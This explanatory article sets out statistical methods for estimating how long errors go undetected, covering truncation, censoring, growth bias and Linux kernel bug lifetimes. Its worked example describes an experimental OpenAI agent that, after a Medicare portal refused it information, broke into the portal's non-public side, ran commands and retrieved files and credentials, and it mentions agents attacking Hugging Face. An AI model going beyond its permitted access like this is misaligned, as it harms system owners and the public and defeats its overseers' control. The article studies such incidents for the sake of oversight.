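# Estimating how long errors go undetected when many have not yet been found

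## The dates in an error's history, and the two kinds of missing data

Detection latency is the time between when an error is made and when it is found. Software engineers measure it for bugs, and auditors measure it for false entries in accounts. Interest in it has grown as companies give AI systems longer tasks, because people who no longer watch each step depend on finding the mistakes afterwards. People build much more on mistakes that take a year to surface than on those found within a day.

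The time an error goes undetected is its discovery date minus its origin date. On any given day, many of the errors made so far have no discovery date yet, so an average can include only those already found, which tend to be the ones that were quick to find. When the volume of work is growing fast, most errors are also so recent that any discovery so far must have been quick.

Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak. They want to estimate the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms, but they mostly hear of infected people only once symptoms appear. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, describe any such delay as the time from a primary event, such as infection, to a secondary event, such as first symptoms, and note that the primary event often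 goes unobserved. Their terms apply to errors almost unchanged, with the making of the error as the primary event and its discovery as the secondary event.

### One error and its dates

An error is anything in a piece of work that departs from what someone asked for or permitted, whether or not anyone has noticed it. One case from June 2026 has unusually well-documented dates. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces the company's statement, reports that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. Instead it got into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal that the agency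 Services Australia runs for the national health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files.

Australia's deputy prime minister explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the portal had already refused the agent certain information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models acted "in ways they were not authorised to". So the episode was an error under the definition from the moment it began, weeks before anybody knew about it.

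Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The last date, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Event | Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaks into the portal | 19 June, around 4–5 am | 0 |
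| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | at most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. The two accounts are consistent, because early morning on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in the United States.

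The *origin date* is the day the error happened, here 19 June. The *discovery date* is the day someone recognised it, here 12 August at the latest. *Latency* is the time between them, here at most 54 days. The *report date* is the day the error entered the record an analyst is using, and the *reporting delay* is the time from discovery to report. For a record kept by Services Australia, the report date is 10 September and the reporting delay is at least 29 days. OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. For a record compiled from newspapers, the report date is 24 September and the reporting delay is two weeks longer, but the latency is the same.

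The last date is the *analysis date*, the day on which an analyst reads the record. The record cannot include anything later. On 1 September, OpenAI had known of the breach for at least twenty days, but an analyst reading the agency's record that day would not have found the breach in it.

### From one latency to a distribution

Errors of the same kind take different amounts of time to discover, so we need to estimate a distribution. Let L be the latency of an error picked at random, and let t be an age in days since the origin date. The *distribution function*, F(t) = P(L ≤ t), is the share of errors discovered by age t. The *survival function*, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the share still undiscovered at that age. The *density*, f(t), is the slope of F, or the share of all errors discovered per day around age t.

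The *discovery hazard* compares those discoveries with the errors that were still there to be discovered:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The hazard at age t is the rate of discovery among errors still undiscovered at that age. Any one of these functions determines the others. In particular, S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from age 0 to age t.

The simplest case is a constant hazard. If h(t) = 1/μ at every age, then S(t) = exp(−t/μ), and latency follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. Suppose μ is 100 days and 1,000 errors are made on the same day. People find about 95 of them in the first ten days. By day 100 they have found 632, and in the next ten days they find only about 35 more. The number found per day has fallen by almost two thirds because fewer errors are left to find, not because people are searching less well. In both ten-day periods they find 9.5 per cent of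 the errors that were still hidden at the start. Half the errors are found by day 69, and about 50 are still hidden at day 300. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, which means that an error that has already been hidden for 100 days will stay hidden for another 100 on average.

Real hazards are rarely constant. If reviewers check work while it is fresh and then move on, the hazard falls with age, and a yearly audit makes it jump. In the Medicare case the hazard was probably close to zero for some weeks. It rose after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company began reviewing earlier runs. Without that review, the breach might never have been found. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency, as Information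 Age reports in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The exponential is still the right place to start, because one number describes it completely and every distortion of the data changes that number.

### Censoring and truncation

Suppose six pieces of work each contain one error, and an analyst reads the record on day 100. The discovery days and latencies in the table come from hindsight. On day 100, the analyst has the origin days and one of the last two columns, depending on how the record came about.

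| Error | Origin day | Discovery day | Latency | Latency in a list of found errors | Latency in a list of all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 150 | 120 | no row | more than 70 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 70 | 160 | 90 | no row | more than 30 |
| F | 80 | 125 | 45 | no row | more than 20 |

The list of found errors is *right-truncated*, meaning that it includes only errors found by the analysis date. Bug trackers and incident databases generally work this way. On day 100, an analyst with such a list sees errors A, B and D but cannot tell from it how many others exist.

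Truncation also acts on the errors that did get in. D dates from day 50, so it could only appear on the list with a latency of 50 days or less. epinowcast's *Guide to the statistical models implemented in epidist*, the manual for a software package that estimates epidemic delays, gives the general rule. With o for the origin date and A for the analysis date, the density of latencies in a truncated record is

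f(t) / F(A − o), for t below A − o,

and zero beyond. The division takes the whole probability and spreads it over the latencies short enough to fit. The manual's own example is a delay that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1: truncated at 0.5, it becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. For the exponential with μ = 100 and a window of 50 days, F(50) is 0.39, so latencies that fit the window look about two and a half times as common as they are, and longer ones seem not to exist.

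The list of all the work is *right-censored*. Each piece of work gets a row when it is done, and the analyst follows it until an error surfaces or the analysis date arrives. C, E and F have no known latency yet, but their rows still give a lower bound on it. C's latency is more than 70, and the model gives the probability of that as S(70), which is 0.50 when μ is 100. The analyst can also count the open cases.

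Truncation and censoring are easy to confuse because both mainly affect long latencies. They differ in which event creates a row in the data. A record is truncated if the discovery creates the row, and censored if the work itself does. Charniga and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that under truncation the primary event is observed only once the secondary event has been identified.

An analyst can also turn the better record into the worse one by dropping rows C, E and F because they have no number to average. That leaves 20, 70 and 15, the same values as in the truncated list. Charniga and colleagues say that excluding right-censored data is equivalent to right-truncating it, and leads to underestimation of the delay. Here the average is 35 days against a true 60, though the size of the shortfall in general depends on how fast the work is growing.

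OpenAI has the makings of both records. By the hearing of 6 October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and a list of those incidents is truncated. It also had logs of the runs themselves, back to November 2025 and amounting to about 50 petabytes, which it was searching with its own models. A table with one row per run would be censored. On 31 July the run that broke into the Medicare portal would have had a row in that table, reading "more than 42 days", and no row in any list of incidents. (Most runs presumably contain no error at all, and would sit in the table with no discovery date for ever. The six-error example leaves that complication out, and it needs a model of its own.)

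### Forward and backward distributions

Latencies can be grouped by when the errors were made or by when they were found. A *cohort* is a set of errors, or of pieces of work, with origin dates in the same period. The *forward distribution* comes from following a cohort over time and recording how long each discovery takes. The *backward distribution* comes from taking the errors found in the same period and looking up when each was made. The Medicare breach has the same latency in both, but it is grouped with errors made in June in the forward distribution and with errors found in August in the backward distribution.

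Of the six errors, A, B and C were made by day 30, with latencies of 20, 70 and 120 days and an average of 70 days. B and D were found between day 51 and day 100, with an average latency of 42.5 days. Both averages are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

The forward distribution describes how errors get discovered, and it stays the same as long as people search in the same way. The backward distribution mixes that with how much work people were doing at each earlier date. Suppose that half of all errors take 10 days to find and the other half take 100. If the number of errors made per day never changes, today's discoveries split evenly between the two. Now let the daily number be 100 a hundred days ago and 200 ten days ago. Today's discoveries then consist of 50 slow ones and 100 quick ones, so two thirds of them are quick, though no error has become any easier to find.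 In symbols, if N(s) is the rate at which errors are made on day s, the backward distribution on day s is

b(t) = N(s − t) f(t) / D,

where D is the total rate of discovery on day s: the sum of N(s − t) f(t) over all latencies t. Growth gives extra weight to short latencies. Decline gives extra weight to long ones, and steady work makes b and f equal.

A backward distribution is complete because every error in it has both dates, so right truncation does not affect it. Charniga and colleagues still recommend always working with forward distributions and correcting for truncation and censoring, because this has proved more robust than trying to undo the effect of growth on a backward distribution. Their advice matters more than usual for work delegated to AI systems. "The errors we found this quarter took on average three weeks to find" describes a backward distribution, and that average can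 fall every quarter merely because the amount of work is growing.

### Dating the start, and choosing the end

Every error so far has had an exact origin date, but often the record gives only a range, and the date is then *interval-censored*. SBS News's first report dated the breach only to June. A record of "made in June, found in August" would allow any latency from 32 to 91 days. The tabled documents fix the origin to within an hour, but the discovery date is still a range. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, according to The Straits Times, and had documented it by the 12th, so the latency is 43 to 54 days. The usual method is to replace the density at a guessed point with the probability of the whole interval, F(54) − F(43), which is about 0.07 for the exponential with μ = 100.

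Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how long errors go undetected. The epidist manual reports that ignoring the rounding of both events to whole days biases the mean by about a day, which is negligible for errors that last for months but large for errors that a test suite catches within hours. Growth in the number of errors also causes bias when the origin date is known only to within a wide interval. If the number of errors doubles every thirty days, about 59 per cent of those made in a thirty-day month fall in its second half, so using the midpoint as the origin date makes latencies slightly too long on average.

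Choosing which events to date matters more than dating them precisely. Even the start is open to dispute in the Medicare case, because the incident contains two errors. One is the agent's break-in on 19 June. The other is the older weakness that let it in, which was in a legacy portal and has no start date in the published timeline. A study of AI agents' conduct and a study of government software would therefore use different origin dates for the same incident.

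There are at least three candidates for the date of discovery. Someone may see the traces of an event before anyone recognises it as an error. IT-Online reports that OpenAI's review had picked up its agents' activity at the Victorian Department of Health by mid-August, but that at the end of September the company still called it "unclear" how far the information should have been accessible. At that point, the event had a date when people saw it but no date when they concluded it was an error. People can also recognise different parts of an error at different times. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If the error under study is "took credentials", those two documents suggest that it was discovered after the break-in itself was reported.

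Repair comes later still. According to Information Age, the portal was still being repaired on 14 September. The time from breach to repair is therefore right-censored: it is known only to exceed 87 days.

All of these end points are legitimate. For diseases whose first symptoms are vague, Charniga and colleagues suggest estimating delays under more than one definition of onset, such as the first symptom of any kind and then the rash in measles. The same approach suits errors, because time to recognition measures how well people search, while time to repair measures how long the damage can continue. Latencies of 54 days and more than 87 days can both be correct for the same breach, but a comparison between two groups of errors is not valid if their latencies are measured to different end points.

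## Why the average latency of found errors is too short

Suppose a company doubles the work it gives to AI agents every four months, and the agents' errors double with it. Half of all the errors the agents have made then date from the last four months, three quarters from the last eight and seven eighths from the last twelve. An error that takes a year to find can be on today's list of found errors only if it was made at least a year ago, and only an eighth of the errors are that old. The list therefore includes almost all the errors that take only hours to find, but half of those that take four months, an eighth of those that take a year and one sixty-fourth of those that take two years.

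The average latency in such a list is too low. The size of the bias depends on the growth rate and the true latency, and there is a one-line formula for it when latencies follow an exponential distribution.

### How growth shortens the average

Let M(s) be the number of errors with an origin date up to s, and let A be the analysis date. Assume that f(x), the density of latencies, is the same for errors of every date. An error with latency x is on the list if its origin date is A − x or earlier. The number of listed errors with a latency near x is therefore proportional to

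f(x) M(A − x).

This holds for any history of work, smooth or jagged. If the rate of new errors grows as e^(rs), the running total M(s) grows as e^(rs) too, and M(A − x) is simply M(A) times e^(−rx). The density of latencies on the list is then

g(x) = f(x) e^(−rx) / π, with π = ∫ f(x) e^(−rx) dx,

where the integral runs over all latencies. The divisor π makes g add up to one, but it also has a meaning of its own: it is the share of all errors so far that someone has found. The analysis date has dropped out of both formulas. Under steady growth the distortion is the same this year as last year, and waiting does not cure it, because by the time the slow errors surface a larger crop of new ones has joined them.

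Now let latency be exponential with mean μ. Multiplying exp(−x/μ) by e^(−rx) gives another exponential, with hazard 1/μ + r in place of 1/μ. On the list, growth at rate r looks exactly like an extra discovery hazard of r. Hence

average latency of found errors = μ / (1 + rμ)

share of errors found = 1 / (1 + rμ).

If the true mean latency is 12 months and the doubling time is four months, r is 0.173 per month and rμ is 2.08. The found errors then have an average latency of 12 / 3.08 = 3.9 months and make up 32 per cent of existing errors. An analyst who took 3.9 months as the true mean would believe that errors are found about three times as fast as they are.

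| Work doubles every | Average on the list if the true mean is 12 months | Share found | Average on the list if the true mean is 24 months | Share found | Highest possible average, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never (no growth) | 12.0 | nearly all | 24.0 | nearly all | none |
| 12 months | 7.1 | 59% | 10.1 | 42% | 17.3 |
| 4 months | 3.9 | 32% | 4.7 | 19% | 5.8 |

The no-growth row applies to work that has been going on for a very long time. If the true mean latency is 12 months, then after five years of steady work 80 per cent of errors would have been found, with an average latency of 9.1 months. After twenty years the average would be 11.4 months. So truncation shortens the average even without growth, but in that case the effect shrinks over time.

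In the bottom row, the average changes little with the true latency, which is a problem for anyone who tracks it over time. If the true latency doubles from 12 months to 24, the average on the list rises by only 23 days. Near 12 months, each extra month of true latency adds about three days. Errors with a true mean of ten years would average 5.5 months on the list, and the average stays below 1/r, or 5.8 months, for any exponential latency. A change in growth affects the average far more. If a company with a true latency of 12 months went from doubling its work every year to doubling it every four months, its average would fall from 7.1 months to 3.9 once the new pace had settled in, even though the company was no better at finding errors.

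Epidemiologists have used the same formula for the share found. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) applies it to the death rate early in an outbreak, when many patients who will die are still alive. If cases double every 20 days and death follows notification by nine days on average, 1/(1 + rμ) is 0.76, so dividing deaths by cases gives a death rate about 24 per cent too low. The paper also simulates outbreaks with values close to those of the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, up to the point where health authorities know of 4,500 cases. The known cases made up 70 per cent of all infections on average, and between 68 and 72 per cent in 95 per cent of the runs, which is almost exactly the share given by π. The formula therefore works well when the analyst knows the growth rate and the true delay, but with errors the true delay is unknown.

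### The ceiling depends on the shape of the distribution

The limit of 1/r belongs to the exponential case. A gamma distribution shows what happens otherwise. It has a mean μ and a shape k. At k = 1 it is the exponential. With k above 1 the discovery hazard starts at zero and rises, as it might if an error had to cause some damage before anyone could notice it. With k below 1 the hazard is highest at the start and then falls, as it does when reviewers look hard at fresh work and seldom go back. The formulas become

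average latency of found errors = μ / (1 + rμ/k)

share of errors found = (1 + rμ/k)^(−k),

and the ceiling is k/r. The table keeps the true mean at 12 months and the doubling time at four.

| Shape of the latency distribution | Average on the list, months | Share found | Ceiling, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, k = ½ (falling hazard) | 2.3 | 44% | 2.9 |
| Exponential, k = 1 | 3.9 | 32% | 5.8 |
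| Gamma, k = 3 (rising hazard) | 7.1 | 21% | 17.3 |
| Every error takes exactly 12 months | 12.0 | 12.5% | none |

Britton and Scalia Tomba work through a case with k = 3. The interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes has a mean of 15 days, and the epidemic grows at 3.87 per cent a day. Investigators who trace back from newly infected people to their sources would observe a mean interval of 12.6 days. If the interval were exponentially distributed with the same 15-day mean, they would observe a mean of 9.5 days.

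The average and the share found move in opposite directions down the table. When every error takes exactly a year to find, the list gives the right average but leaves out seven errors in eight. The list with an accurate average can thus be the least complete, and the average alone doesn't show which row applies. Work that reviewers check while it is fresh probably belongs near the top, where the ceiling is lower than 1/r.

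The ceiling exists because the factor e^(−rx) excludes nearly all latencies beyond a few multiples of 1/r. When true latencies are much longer than that, an exponential density is almost flat over the range that remains visible, so the listed latencies nearly follow e^(−rx), whose mean is 1/r. Close to the ceiling, the average latency therefore mostly reflects how fast the work is growing and contains almost no information about how long errors go undetected.

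### How fast AI-written work is growing

A doubling time of four months is longer than the available counts for code show. These counts come from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. A *commit* is a saved set of changes to a project, and a *pull request* is a proposal to merge changes into it. Many coding agents add a line crediting themselves to their commits or pull requests, and anyone can search for that line.

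*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counted 16.46 million public commits that credited an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. If growth was steady, the monthly rate was r = ln(19.8)/12, or 0.249, and the count doubled every 2.8 months. If the number of errors grew at the same rate and errors took 12 months to find on average, people would have found a quarter of them so far, after an average of 3.0 months. With a true mean of 24 months, they would have found 14 per cent, after an average of 3.4 months. However long the true mean, the average for found errors would not exceed four months at this growth rate.

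Pull request counts give a similar figure. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by Amplifying, a company that tracks coding agents, has weekly counts for four products for both September 2025 and the week of 26 October 2026. Marked pull requests per week rose from 7,700 to 1.6 million for Anthropic's Claude Code, from 82,000 to 318,000 for OpenAI's Codex, from 2,600 to about 23,000 for Google's Jules, and from 680 to about 10,600 for Cognition's Devin. The total rose 21-fold in about thirteen months, which means it doubled about every three months.

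The agreement between the two counts offers limited reassurance, because both depend on marks that agents leave on the same website and one product dominates both. Claude Code accounts for 87 per cent of the commits that Malo and colleagues found. They note that attribution is optional, that some searches came back incomplete, and that overlapping signatures and copied projects can inflate the total. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), some of its large counts can swing by 30 to 40 per cent between runs. A change in how agents mark their commits can also look like a change in how much work they do. The agent Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, then began marking roughly a million commits a month.

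The total number of commits by people and machines does not depend on marks. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) reproduces a post in which GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, put the total at 1 billion for 2025 and 275 million a week in April 2026. The April rate is about fourteen times the weekly average for 2025, so the surge in activity is real. It is harder to tell whether the amount of work grew as much, because agents differ greatly in how finely they divide a task into commits. Amplifying counts 42.5 attributed commits for every pull request opened by Claude Code and 2.2 for every one opened by GitHub's Copilot.

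The formula also needs the growth rate of errors, which equals the growth rate of work only if the number of errors per commit stays the same. If agents halved their error rate every year, r would fall from 0.249 to 0.191 and the ceiling would rise from 4.0 months to 5.2. An overestimate of this size would change the figures, but the average would still be too short. Even if errors really doubled every 5.6 months, half as fast as the count of marked commits implies, a true mean of 12 months would show as 4.8, with 40 per cent of errors found.

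Constant growth is the weakest of the assumptions. *Agentic Much?* (2026) dates the adoption of coding agents in 26,883 GitHub projects. Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025 and again in mid-May, slowed from September to December, and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. Claude Code's weekly pull requests were down 2 per cent over the last four weeks of Amplifying's series. When growth is this uneven, an analyst should use the general formula, f(x) M(A − x), with the actual running total for M. The formula also shows that when growth stalls, recent errors no longer far outnumber old ones, errors that took a long time to find make up more of the list, and the average latency climbs towards its true value. A manager could easily mistake this rise for a decline in the quality of checking.

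### Growth bias and truncation are the same distortion

Growth shifts the backward distribution towards short latencies, and truncation removes long ones from a list of found errors. Under exponential growth, these are the same problem and don't need separate corrections.

When the rate of new errors grows as e^(rs), the backward distribution becomes f(x) e^(−rx) / π, which is the density g derived above for the whole truncated list. The two match because the list combines every past day's discoveries, and under steady exponential growth each day's discoveries have the same distribution of latencies.

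An analyst who corrects for both truncation and growth therefore removes the same distortion twice. In the exponential case, the hazard estimated from the list is 1/μ + r, and one correction subtracts r. If the true mean is 12 months and work doubles every 12 months, the mean estimated from the list is 7.1 months. Subtracting r once corrects it to 12 months, but subtracting it again raises it to 39. If work doubles every four months, the second subtraction makes the hazard negative, which is impossible for any distribution. In less extreme conditions, the result looks like a long latency, and the analyst would have no sign of the mistake. Charniga and colleagues advise against adjusting for truncation and growth together because the estimated mean is then too high.

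Growth in the number of errors needs no adjustment of its own, though it is easy to think it does. The usual correction for truncation divides each error's density by F(A − o), which already allows for the short time since its origin date o. A recent error needs the same division whether it is one of ten or one of a thousand.

The equivalence holds only when growth is exponential. If the amount of work is steady, the errors found today have the correct mean latency of 12 months, while errors both made and found in the past five years average 9.1 months. If the amount of work is shrinking, the backward distribution leans towards long latencies, and truncation matters less because few errors are recent. Charniga and colleagues advise following cohorts forward from their origin dates, which avoids having to decide which of these situations applies.

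### Twenty years of Linux bugs

The largest set of bug lifetimes we have comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A developer who fixes a kernel bug can add a line beginning with "Fixes:" that names the commit that introduced it. For *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) searched the kernel's history from April 2005 to January 2026 for these lines and looked up the dates of both commits. She found 125,183 pairs, with an average of 2.1 years between bug and fix. Her study appeared on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm, and also presents a model she built to flag risky commits, so she has some reason to stress how long bugs go undetected. However, the kernel's history is public, and others can repeat the count.

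The lifetimes are measured up to the fix, so they include any delay between finding a bug and fixing it. They also cover only well-documented bugs. About 448,000 kernel commits mention a fix in some form, and 28 per cent of them have a proper tag.

| Year the bug entered the kernel | Bugs on record | Age in January 2026, years | Average lifetime, years | Share fixed within one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
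| 2010 | 1,033 | 15 to 16 | 9.9 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 11 to 12 | 3.9 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 7 to 8 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 3 to 4 | 0.8 | 69% |

Qu warns against concluding that kernel developers fixed bugs twelve times as fast in 2022 as in 2010, although the data seem to show this, because a bug introduced in 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years. She calls the data right-censored, but they are right-truncated, because a bug enters the dataset only once it is fixed. She therefore could not count the bugs still open from each year and adjust for them.

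She offers the last column as a fairer comparison and calls its rise from 0 to 69 per cent "real progress". The numerator treats all four cohorts alike, because it counts only bugs fixed within one year. But the denominator is the number of bugs fixed so far, which is more nearly complete for old cohorts than for new ones. The column therefore measures F(1) / F(age), where F(t) is the share of a cohort's bugs fixed within t years. Suppose that discovery never changed, and that developers always fixed 40 per cent of bugs within one year, 65 per cent within four and 95 per cent within sixteen. The 2010 cohort would then show 0.40/0.95, or 42 per cent, and the 2022 cohort 0.40/0.65, or 62 per cent, so the column would rise by twenty points without any progress.

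Truncation cannot explain why the share fixed within a year is zero, because it removes long lifetimes and should make that share too high. It cannot explain the average of 9.9 years either. If bugs become less likely to surface in any given year as they age, the lifetimes that fit into a sixteen-year window must average less than eight years, so short lifetimes must be missing from the 2010 cohort. The obvious explanation is that developers did fix many bugs from 2010 within a year or two, but were not yet using the tag, or not in the form that Qu's search requires, with at least twelve characters of the commit's identifier. A comparison that starts in 2010 therefore mostly measures how developers wrote their commit messages. The average also gives a rough date for when the tag came into general use. If the record held only lifetimes between a and 16 years, their average could be at most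 (a + 16)/2, so an average of 9.9 requires a to be at least 3.8, which puts the date at about 2014 or later. This date is inferred from her figures, and gradual adoption would make it less precise, but the steep increase in recorded bugs between 2010 and 2018 supports it.

The share of bugs fixed within a year rose from 54 per cent for 2018 bugs to 69 per cent for 2022 bugs, a period when the tag was probably in wide use. The whole rise could occur without any faster discovery if 78 per cent of the bugs fixed within eight years were fixed within four. That figure looks a little low, given that 86.5 per cent of all bugs on record lasted less than five years, though the record overstates the share of short lifetimes. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real. Qu plausibly credits automated testing tools such as Syzkaller, released in 2015, which feeds the kernel unusual inputs to trigger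 failures. She could find out how much of the improvement is real by dropping every 2018 bug that took more than four years to fix, which would give both cohorts about the same window.

Under endless exponential growth, bugs fixed in one year would have the same average lifetime as all the bugs on the list. In Qu's data, bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, against 2.1 years for bugs fixed in any year. She attributes the gap to very old bugs that were finally found in 2025, and concludes that the 2025 figures were biased upwards. It is at least as likely that the full history is biased downwards, because the record begins in 2005. A bug fixed in 2010 could have a recorded lifetime of at most five years, while one fixed in 2025 could have lasted twenty. The longest lifetime she found, 20.7 years, is as long as the record. The gap is also widest where bugs last longest. Networking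 bugs averaged 5.2 years among the 2025 fixes and 2.9 in the full history, while bugs in graphics code, which developers find quickly, averaged 1.4 years in both. A short record would produce this pattern, since it hardly affects latencies much shorter than itself.

Security flaws seem to last longer than kernel bugs in general. According to GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), vulnerabilities in open-source packages often go undetected for more than four years before disclosure, and a fix then typically follows in just over four weeks. The four-year figure is hard to compare with Qu's average of 2.1 years, because GitHub measures the time until disclosure and Qu measures the time until the fix. Also, only 158 of her records have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly listed vulnerability. Both averages include only errors that someone has found, so for any code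 base that has been growing, the true means are probably higher.

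## Correcting latency when only found errors are on record

If a list of found errors gives the origin and discovery dates of every error, an analyst can estimate latency better than by averaging the list. The analyst then knows how long each error took to find and the longest it could have taken and still be on the list, which is the time from its origin to the analysis. A latency of one month means little for an error made two months ago, because the error would not be on the list if it had taken more than two months to find. For an error made six months ago, the same latency is some evidence that errors are found quickly.

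### Dividing by the chance of being listed

Let x_i be the latency of error i and c_i its limit, and suppose the density f depends on something unknown, such as the mean μ. An analyst who ignored truncation would pick the μ that makes the product of all the f(x_i) as large as possible. The correction is to maximise this instead:

L(μ) = ∏ f(x_i) / F(c_i)

This is the *conditional likelihood*. Each factor is the density already given for a truncated record, and that density covers only latencies short enough to be on the list.

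If latency is exponential with a mean of either 2 or 20 months, then without the division, an error with a latency of one month favours the shorter mean by more than six to one. If the error's limit is two months, the corrected densities are 0.48 for the shorter mean and 0.50 for the longer, so the error hardly favours either. If its limit is six months, the densities are 0.32 and 0.18, and the error favours the shorter mean by less than two to one.

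The analyst needs no growth rate because the division already accounts for growth. The method also applies outside epidemics. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* compares the naive likelihood with a truncation-corrected one for drug side effects, which enter a database only after a patient has had the reaction.

Six errors have the following (latency, limit) pairs, in months: (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (1, 6), (4, 6) and (2, 8). Their average latency is 1.8 months. With an exponential distribution, the conditional likelihood is highest at a mean of 4.2 months, but the peak is so flat that a 95 per cent interval starts at 1.1 months and has no upper end. Six errors are very few, but a long list can have the same problem when discovery is very slow. The latencies that fit within their limits are then spread almost evenly between zero and the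 limit, so they average about half the limit. If the average latency on a list is at least half the average limit, the exponential likelihood keeps rising as the mean μ grows and has no peak. For these six errors, half the average limit is 2.3 months, which is above their average latency, so the likelihood does have a peak.

Some lists also leave out errors that people found too early. The Linux record probably lacks most bugs that developers fixed before about 2014, when the "Fixes:" tag came into general use. A bug from 2010 would then appear in the record only if its latency was between roughly 4 and 16 years, so the right divisor is F(16) − F(4). Statisticians call this double truncation, and *Censored lifespans in a double-truncated sample* (2025) develops maximum likelihood estimation for exponential distributions with this kind of truncation.

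### Counting down from the longest latency

The conditional likelihood needs a formula for f. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, avoided choosing one by analysing the data in reverse time. Applied to errors, this means estimating, among errors that surfaced by age x, the share that surfaced exactly at x. A list of found errors is enough to estimate this share, but not the ordinary discovery hazard, which also depends on the errors still hidden.

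Let d(x) be the number of listed errors with latency x. Let m(x) be the number with a latency of x or less and a limit of x or more. Errors with shorter limits don't count, since they could not have shown a latency of x. Then

q(x) = d(x) / m(x), and F(t) = ∏ (1 − q(x)) over all x greater than t.

The calculation for the six errors starts at the longest latency and works down.

| Latency x, months | d(x) | m(x) | q(x) | Corrected F(x) | Uncorrected F(x) |
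|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Three errors have limits of at least four months, and one of them took four months to find, so an estimated one third of all errors take four months and two thirds surface within two. Five errors were found within two months and have limits of at least two months. Three of these were found in the first month, so the estimated share for that month is three fifths of two thirds, or 0.40. The remaining 0.27 take two months. The estimated mean is therefore 0.40 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 + 0.33 × 4, or 2.27 months, compared with a plain average of 1.83.

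The same figures give a rough count of all errors, including those not yet found. An error with a limit of two or three months had a 0.67 chance of being on the list, so each of the three such errors on it represents 1.5 errors. The six listed errors therefore represent about 7.5 in total.

Every value in the corrected column depends on the first step, which has the least data. The single error that took four months to find lowers F(2) from 1.00 to 0.67. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give a formula for the uncertainty, which yields a 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 0.95 for the 0.67. They recommend ending the estimate at a shorter latency, chosen so that enough cases could have been recorded with a delay that long. In their data on COVID-19 deaths, the longest possible delay was 64 days, but they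 ended the estimate at 31 so that at least 20 people would count at the first step.

### What the list cannot show

The exponential curve gave a mean of 4.2 months for the same six errors, nearly twice the reverse-time estimate. Most of the difference comes from errors that take more than eight months to find. None of these could be on the list, but the curve implies that they make up 15 per cent of all errors. Without them, its mean would be 2.8 months.

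Let x* be the longest latency that the data could show, here eight months. Without a parametric form, an analyst can estimate only F(x)/F(x*), the distribution among errors that surface within x*. Dividing every value of F by a thousand also divides every value of f by a thousand, so each ratio f(x_i)/F(c_i) in the likelihood stays the same. The list is therefore equally compatible with all errors surfacing within eight months and with only a thousandth of them doing so. The six errors on it would represent 7.5 errors in the first case and 7,500 in the second.

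Assuming a parametric form gets around this problem, because fitting the part of the curve covered by the data also determines the rest. But another form may fit that part just as well. The table compares an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 months and a log-logistic distribution, F(x) = x/(x + 7), for a list on which no latency can exceed a year.

| | Exponential | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
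| *Of errors found within 12 months* | | |
| found within 3 months | 46% | 48% |
| found within 6 months | 73% | 73% |
| found within 9 months | 90% | 89% |
| *Of all errors* | | |
| found within 12 months | 86% | 63% |
| found within 2 years | 98% | 77% |
| found within 5 years | almost 100% | 90% |
| Median latency | 4.2 months | 7 months |
| Mean latency | 6 months | infinite |

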